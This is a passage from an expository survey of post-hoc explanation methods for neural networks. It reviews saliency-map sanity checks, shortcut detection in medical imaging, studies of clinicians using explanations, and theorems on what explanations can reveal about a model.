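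In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, so the networks had learned nothing general about the classes. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input also kept the digit's shape, although the signs of the scores changed. Someone who judged these maps by eye could mistake them for explanations of a working classifier.

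### The dispute over the scrambling test

A method can pass the scrambling test without being informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine structural similarity, one of the measures that the test uses to compare maps. For two maps $A$ and $B$ it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

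where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as almost completely different. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The gradient's good results may partly reflect how noisy its maps are.

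Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when only the upper layers are randomized. The network still has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the whole network, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In one of their examples, the surface of a lake was irrelevant to the network in both cases.

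Randomising weights barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unaltered. Randomising the weights of a single layer left its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes clearly correlated with the original ones. In such a case, the attribution map should also stay similar.

These arguments apply only to partial scrambling, so they do not explain why guided backpropagation gave much the same map when all the layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, the method partly reconstructs the input image instead of explaining the prediction.

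Binder and colleagues found that another test conflicts with the scrambling results. When they covered parts of an image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the change in output much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. This shows that scrambling results alone are not enough to rank methods. It does not establish that guided backpropagation is faithful, because this is a form of deletion test, and a map that follows edges may do well on it wherever edges carry most of the information.

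The choice of images also affects the test. In a picture with a single object, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps do not prove that a method ignores the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

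*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that don't modify the gradients during the backward pass are sensitive to scrambling. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' result for signed maps. Binder and colleagues report that other researchers also found that integrated gradients passes when the signs are kept.

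So the original verdict on integrated gradients depended heavily on discarding the signs, and the verdict on guided backpropagation depends partly on the task. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a method gives the same map for a trained and a fully random network, that map cannot show what the network learned.

Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when maps pass this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer, and found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Maps of random noise would also have shown little similarity, so this conclusion needs support from another kind of test.

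### Images with a known answer

Nobody knows which pixels of an ordinary photograph contain all the evidence for its class. Bhalla and colleagues therefore consider partly artificial datasets essential for checking a method before applying it to real data.

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, BlockMNIST. Each image has a signal block and a null block, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the null block contains the same square pattern in every image. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

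The researchers call it feature leakage when the gradient marks both where the digit is in this image and where it is in other images. They prove that this occurs in a simplified version of the task, for networks with one very wide hidden layer.

In an even simpler version, each image is a pair of numbers. One number is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other is 0. The score $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every image correctly, but its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 1), so the 0 gets as much credit as the number that gives the class. A different model could ignore values between −0.5 and 0.5. It would classify the same images correctly, and its gradient at (1, 0) would be (1, 0).

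The gradient (1, 1) correctly describes the first model, whose score would change if the empty position changed. But the common reading of the map, that the highest-scoring pixels are the evidence in this particular image, is wrong here. Gradient times input gives the expected answer, (1, 0), only because we encoded the empty position as 0. If its value were 0.5 in every image, the model $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ would do the same job, and gradient times input at (1, 0.5) would give the empty position half as much credit as the signal.

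Knowing which features matter in the data therefore does not always tell us which ones the model uses. An adversarial perturbation controls the cause of a prediction more directly. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) divided 112 of their own photographs into regions and altered the pixels in one region at a time to make Inception v3 classify the photograph as a wolf spider. This worked in 608 cases. A good attribution map for the new prediction should point to the altered region.

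The researchers selected the highest-scoring pixels in each map and measured their overlap with that region, repeating this for 20 different pixel counts per image. They ranked three methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) each time. LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the gradient 2.58. All three located the attack better than a random choice of pixels.

LIME had an advantage because it scores whole patches of similar colour, and the attacked regions were also such patches, though a different algorithm had drawn them. The overlap measure favours compact areas over scattered pixels. Guided backpropagation may have benefited from its sensitivity to edges, since the attack added fine noise to one region. An edge filter would have been an informative control. Göpfert and colleagues also point out that pixels outside the region can contribute to the new prediction, so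 the correct attribution is only partly known.

### Does a better-looking map mean less reliance on a shortcut?

Researchers can use a planted cue to test the network's behaviour as well as its maps. If most pictures of shoes in a training set have a red square in the corner, a network may learn to recognise the square instead of the shoe. This kind of cue is called a shortcut. Medical images contain real ones, such as markers and dark borders in photographs of skin lesions.

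Explanation-guided learning is meant to prevent this during training. People mark the region of each image that should matter, and the training objective uses these marks, classically by adding a penalty when the network's attribution map doesn't match them. Researchers hope that a network whose maps highlight the right evidence will also use it.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this hope. They pasted pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST onto CIFAR10 photographs and trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) to name the clothing. The shortcut was either a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. It matched equally often in one test set and was random in another. The details below are for the ResNet18,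 but the transformer's results were similar overall.

Without guidance, the networks used the shortcuts. When the shortcut matched the class more often in training, the networks were more accurate on the first set of test images and less accurate on the second.

The study compared four forms of guidance. Two of them change the training images. Sufficiency also trains the network on the clothing alone against a plain background, and Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability when the clothing is covered. The other two act on the gradient map. If $\xi$ is the map, scaled so that its scores are positive and add up to 1, and $m$ is the mask that marks the clothing, they add the penalties

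$$L_{\text{Invariance}} = \sum_{i}\xi_i\,(1-m_i), \qquad L_{\text{Alignment}} = 1-\cos(\xi, m).$$

Invariance penalises scores outside the clothing, and Alignment penalises any difference in shape between the map and the mask.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance without an attribution map, by testing the networks on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut. The difference between the two accuracies shows which kind of evidence a network depends on more.

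They then computed maps with six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP. They measured plausibility mainly as the share of the total absolute score that fell on the clothing. For faithfulness they used a deletion test that removes pixels in both orders. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still predicts the original class after $i$ steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Let $L_i$ be the same with the lowest-scoring pixels first. The deletion score is

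$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i), \qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

The earliest steps get the most weight. For pixel maps, each step removes 5% of the pixels, so the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of about 0.17.

| Guidance | Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Reliance on the clothing | Share of the map on the clothing | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
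| Sufficiency | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background cues | Clearest gains, in the same cases | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Uncertainty | Rarely better | Inconsistent | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |
| Invariance and Alignment | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Largest gains | Sometimes higher, mainly for gradient-based maps |

Better-looking maps did not reliably mean that the model relied less on the shortcut. Penalties on the map raised the share of the map's score that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Guidance that changed the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the guidance using the same measure they report, accuracy on the test images with random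 shortcuts.

The type of shortcut affected the network's behaviour. Sufficiency works by showing the network images without the shortcut, which is easy when the shortcut is a square in the corner. A tint also covers the clothing, so cutting out the background does not remove it, and no form of guidance gave strong, reliable improvements for the tint.

The improvement in the maps also differed across the six methods. The penalties used the plain gradient during training, and the improvement carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which build on gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. An engineer who checked the retrained network only with the method used in training would therefore overestimate the improvement.

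Faithfulness did not track either of the other two measures. With background shortcuts that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the network rely more on the clothing and improved its accuracy when the shortcut was random, but the deletion score fell for all six methods. With coloured squares that matched the class equally often, combining all four forms of guidance improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the deletion score again fell across methods.

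Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance increased the map's emphasis on the clothing more than it increased the network's reliance on it. Before guidance, a map that highlighted the coloured square was implausible but faithful, because the network did depend on the square. Afterwards, the map looked plausible, but the network was still somewhat sensitive to the square.

The deletion score is open to the objection that removing pixels creates unnatural images. Sufficiency also gets the network used to plain backgrounds, so its prediction may hold for longer whichever pixels are removed first, which would lower any map's score. The researchers got similar results when they added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them, so this effect is less likely to be the whole explanation.

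The dataset is artificial, and real shortcuts are rarely so easy to isolate. When an engineer can isolate one, showing the network only the shortcut gives better evidence of whether the network relies on it than any of the six maps. In this study, that test identified the networks trained on coloured squares even when the square matched the class only half the time.

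## Do explanations help people notice that a model is wrong?

Researchers who plant a shortcut know what to look for in the explanation map, but an engineer or doctor who uses explanations in practice usually doesn't know which shortcut a model has learned, or whether it has learned one.

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing a face.

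### Maps that exposed a fault

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises local image patterns statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

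The network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag avoids the main problem with deletion tests because most horse photographs have no tag, so the edited image is still ordinary.

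The neural network had also learned a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, but found it with spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps. The aeroplane maps formed distinct groups, and the padding stood out in one of them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

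DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the approach of several published systems. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from publications and websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

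An ordinary accuracy test first revealed the problem, when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then computed maps with expected gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted image edges and similar regions, as well as laterality markers, the small labels that show the left or right side of the body.

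To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied its odds by about a million. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the image, where they usually appear in the positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57.

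They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the markers and image borders as well as the lungs, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. But the generator learned from the two collections without using the classifiers, so its images alone can't show which of these changes affected the classifications. Swapping only the markers can show whether they had an effect, because the rest of the image stays the same.

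Testing accuracy on data from other hospitals would not have been enough either. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned, also occurred in that data, so a model could use them to do well there without detecting the disease. Maps can therefore reveal shortcuts that accuracy on new data does not, as long as someone tests the suspicion with an experiment.

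### Checking a suspicion and finding an unknown fault

Published successes give a biased picture of how well maps work, because shortcuts that nobody notices in a map don't get written up. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore built faulty models on purpose and tested whether explanations revealed the faults.

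They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. For the faulty models, they added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes made it reassign more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10% for every cue and class.

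They tested three types of explanation:

- Attribution maps, from the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- Concept activation, with a method called TCAV. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. TCAV finds a direction $v$ in one of the network's hidden layers that separates these examples from other images, and computes $\nabla_h f_c \cdot v$, the rate at which the class score changes when the hidden values $h$ move in that direction.
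- Training point ranking, which estimates how much each training image affected the model's error on the image being explained.

When the researchers knew the cue and it was visible, the maps usually showed it. For the bone-age models, the structural similarity between maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, it was at most 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms. Normal models ignored the tag, but their maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it until someone removes the tag and runs the model again.

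An engineer who does not suspect the tag may only look at images without one, and no map of such an image can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps might at least look odd by comparing the faulty model's maps of untagged images with the normal model's. They conclude that the maps gave no clear warning. Their results are less clear than that, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they themselves classify as weak, so the maps evidently differed. But an engineer with only one model would have nothing to compare its maps with, and would not know that the difference came from a tag.

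The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups that the dog-breed models might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a training point ranking, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

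| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who were told about possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had no warning.

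"Ineffective" may be slightly too strong. Participants who had no warning rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, but did not rate it lower when they saw no explanation. Still, a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been used. One-point differences also need caution, because participants who had the warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one.

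Explanations can sometimes reveal an unknown fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped maps from a whole dataset and found a shortcut they had not suspected. This shortcut, the padding, suited the method because it appeared in many images, always at the border. Automatic searches can also fail. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another automatic test for unknown cues and gives a more favourable assessment of some explanation methods.

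### Doctors reading single cases

A doctor who uses a model usually sees one patient's map at a time. A map that highlights an area unrelated to the disease can help her notice a mistake only if the maps of sound predictions reliably highlight the right area.

Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with the regions that human experts marked. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, they examined seven widely used methods on ten conditions, including lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best, but that the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest when the abnormality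 was small or had a complex shape.

Like other localisation tests, this comparison can't show whether the maps or the models were at fault, but the doctor faces the same practical problem either way. Suppose a model relies on a shortcut for 10% of patients, and its map misses the diseased area in 90% of those cases. If the map also misses the area in 5% of the other cases, two-thirds of the maps that miss it indicate a real fault in the model. If the map misses it in 40% of the other cases, only a fifth do. A doctor who kept seeing such maps alongside correct diagnoses would have good reason to start ignoring them.

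Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. A misplaced map may therefore give the doctor some of the same information as a low confidence score.

The most direct evidence on whether clinicians notice a faulty model comes from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

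Each participant was meant to see two cases without a model, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heat maps with the model's predictions. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

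Without a model, the participants were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the accurate model raised it, and the maps did little to prevent this. They improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This doesn't rule out an effect, since an improvement at the upper end of the interval would make up for almost two-thirds of the loss, but clinicians would still have done better without the model.

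The maps failed here although they correctly showed that the model was using the wrong part of the image. Some participants diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the map highlighted bones. Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A highlighted collarbone does not show that the model has estimated the patient's age and treated old age as a sign of pneumonia.

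Other research suggests that an accurate explanation may not be enough. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people struggled to detect the mistakes of a model of house prices, even though the model was linear and they could see its coefficients, which describe a linear model exactly.

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. The study gives little support for relying on that review as a safeguard against a biased model.

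### Studies that found a benefit

Some studies report that explanations help, but they often measure something other than whether people notice a model's mistakes. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

In one study, 118 people were randomly assigned to see explanations in the form of counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. Those who saw counterfactual images scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those in the other two groups. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and higher trust is an improvement only when that trust is warranted.

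In another of the eight studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without a model, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the maps always came last, even that small increase could be partly due to practice.

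The choice of cases can also produce an apparent benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to follow any advice, good or bad, and raises the share who do so from 70% to 85%. Accuracy would rise by 15 percentage points in a study with only correct advice, but in a study with only incorrect advice, the share of participants misled would rise by the same amount.

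A better design also includes wrong advice, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study, or false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested false explanations in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions to make them, and showed them to clinicians without saying they were false. If clinicians respond the same way to false explanations as to real ones, any benefit comes from seeing an explanation and not from its content.

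### When a map is likely to help

The researchers in the successful cases had several advantages over the participants in the clinical study, the most important probably being that they could test their suspicions. DeGrave and colleagues could swap a marker and run the network again, so little harm was done if a map made them wrongly suspect a region. Jabbour's participants had to judge each patient from a fixed set of materials. They could compare the model's advice with the laboratory results, but they could not see what the model would have predicted for the same lungs in a younger patient.

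The task was different too. An engineer who audits a model before a hospital uses it can look at thousands of maps, and a single lead may be enough to expose a fault that affects many patients. A doctor needs to know whether the model is wrong about her patient. Even if she notices something strange in one map, she can't easily tell whether it recurs in others.

Prior suspicion helps because it determines which images people examine. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who want to confirm a visible shortcut with a map to choose images that contain the suspected cue and to explain the class associated with it. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to look for differences between their two sources because they knew how the data was assembled and had already seen accuracy fall at other hospitals. Knowing how a dataset was collected may therefore help expose a shortcut as much as a better explanation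 method would.

A map is also most useful when the location of the cue is enough to identify it. If the map highlights a corner of an image that contains a source tag, the viewer can guess what is wrong. Blur, a colour tint or a patient's age has no such location, so if the map highlights the background or the bones, the viewer still has to work out which property of them the model is using.

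## What can a post-hoc explanation establish about a complex model?

Many clinicians in Jabbour's study failed to draw the right conclusion from an accurate map. But even a reader who reasons perfectly cannot always tell models apart from an explanation, because it describes a model's behavior only at one input or over a limited set of inputs, and very different models can fit the same description.

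### Ruling out possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to what we already know about a model. Suppose we know that a bank's model belongs to some set of functions, such as decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Once we see the model's output for one applicant, we can rule out every function in the set that gives that applicant a different output. An explanation of that output is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

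They measure complexity by how well a set $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random labels. We draw $n$ cases from the data, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1, and look for the function in the set that matches the labels best. The average quality of this match is the Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

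If the set can match any labels, knowing that the model belongs to it does not help us predict how the model treats other applicants.

An explanation can rule out some functions without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is 0 excludes only trees with a boundary exactly at the applicant's data, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set can. An explanation that only repeats the model's output is faithful but rules out no functions.

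### What a gradient says about nearby inputs

The functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + cx^2$ both have the value 0 and the slope 1 at $x = 0$, whatever $c$ is. If $c$ is 1,000,000, their outputs at $x = 0.001$ are 0.001 and 1.001. So if we know only that a function is smooth, its value and gradient at one point do not limit what its value could be at another point, however close.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are not informative about the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Their proof takes a function that fits the random labels well and changes it only in a tiny region around the explained input, so that its gradient at that input matches the explanation. The region is too small to contain any of the sampled cases, so the fit stays the same. This also works for functions that stay close to a straight line, such as the rippled function whose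 gradient reversed within 0.003.

The situation improves if we know that the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. The error of the linear prediction is then limited:

$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

With $\beta = 2$, the prediction is off by at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1. The function $g$ with $c = 1$ reaches this limit. Suppose an applicant's score is −0.03, the bank accepts scores above 0, and the slope for salary is 0.5 in rescaled units. A raise of 0.1 gives a predicted score of 0.02, so the true score lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and the bank will accept her.

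Günther and colleagues show that gradients are informative for functions with limits on both the length of the gradient and its rate of change. A limit on length alone is not enough. The bank could also attest that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the applicant, leaving the rest of the model unrestricted. The certificates for explanation robustness described earlier could support this.

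### Counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

Most counterfactual methods search for a nearby input with a different prediction but do not guarantee that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual gives the class at one more point, and a flexible function can match that class there and take any values elsewhere. The nearest counterfactual is more informative, because every input closer to the applicant must have her class. Suppose that 20% of all cases are closer to her than this counterfactual. With a single random case ($n = 1$), the complexity of the set of differentiable functions then falls from 1 to 0.9, because the functions can no longer match the opposite label when the case is one of that 20%.

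Günther and colleagues study the marginal version of SHAP, which queries the model over a much larger part of the input space than a gradient does. Its scores still depend only on the model's average output and on the model's outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. When all features are continuous, a random case almost never shares a value with her.

The result holds even where SHAP recovers the model's structure. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the SHAP score for salary is the value of the salary function at the applicant's salary, minus that function's average. If the function can jump anywhere, its value may be completely different for someone who earns one euro more.

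An anchor is a rule, such as "salary below €30,000 and more than two open loans", together with its precision. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant. The table summarises the results for all four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is limited in length and changes at a limited rate |
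| Some counterfactual | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth, or the slope has a limit and the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is any continuous function or any tree |
| Marginal SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
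| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | the model is any tree and the rule covers some of the data |

The condition on the slope works much like the one on the gradient's rate of change. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and the counterfactual has a score of 0.2, then every application within 0.1 of it is also acceptable.

### Is "not informative" the same as useless?

Günther and colleagues conclude that users cannot deduce any "tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion goes further than their theorems. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 99%. It counts as uninformative if the model can be a tree of any depth, because some tree can fit any finite set of random labels and still give the anchor's decision for 99% of the cases that satisfy its rule. But the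 bank's model was fixed before we drew the next case. If that case satisfies the rule, it has a 99% chance of getting the same decision, so the user does learn something useful from the anchor.

An ordinary counterfactual also gives an applicant a fact she can use. If the bank tells her it would have accepted her with €5,000 more salary and one fewer loan, she can reapply with exactly those changes, but she cannot be certain that a raise of €4,900 would be enough.

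The positive results are similarly weak, because the definition does not measure how much we learn from an explanation. A gradient counts as informative for any finite $\beta$, even $\beta = 2{,}000{,}000$, which allows the linear prediction to be off by 10,000 at a distance of 0.1. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say which values of $\beta$ would be useful in practice.

They also discuss the objection that a local explanation is only meant to explain one decision, not the rest of the function. They reply that every practical method probes the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily reflects the model's behaviour there, and that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. This is a good argument for testing methods on many inputs, but it doesn't show that an applicant needs to know anything about how the model treats other people.

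Another possible defence is that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The image classifier that relied on a source tag did so consistently, so researchers could find the fault from its maps. Günther and colleagues allow for this defence, noting that image classifiers can combine low curvature with high accuracy. But anyone who makes this defence has to show that the particular model is regular enough, which an explanation alone cannot do.

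### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

People often use attribution scores to answer questions such as whether a higher salary would raise an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to do better than guessing on such questions.

If a model's only feature is salary, then by completeness, integrated gradients with the baseline 0 gives salary a score of $f(1) - f(0)$ for an applicant at $x = 1$. For the model $f(x) = x$, this score is 1. It is also 1 for a second model that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls steadily to 1 at $x = 1$ and 0.9 at $x = 1.1$. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Conversely, we could raise the first model's score to 6 by lowering its output at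 the baseline to −5, without changing the model near the applicant.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline puts some weight outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about. A single training example outside it is enough.
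- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain models with the behaviour in question inside this range and simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with salary" and "it falls". Her sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models for which the second hypothesis is true, and her specificity is the same for the first. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

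$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin instead of using the explanation gives 0.5 for both, and so the same total. The proof constructs two models that have the same score but differ in exactly the way the user asks about, as in the salary example.

These are worst-case figures, so a method could still do well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study averages. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At the input $x = 1$, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. They have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. For a family of such models, Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50%. This range can't hold for every baseline, because with a baseline fixed at 0.9 the signs differ only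 about 1% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each explanation method could tell if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results matter less because each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

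The theorem does not make SHAP scores false. In the salary example, a score of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about a raise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made this kind of inference by treating Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

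They prove that the gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity to a feature when changes to that feature are small enough. How small the changes must be depends on how sharply the model curves, so this agrees with Günther and colleagues' result.

### Asking the model directly

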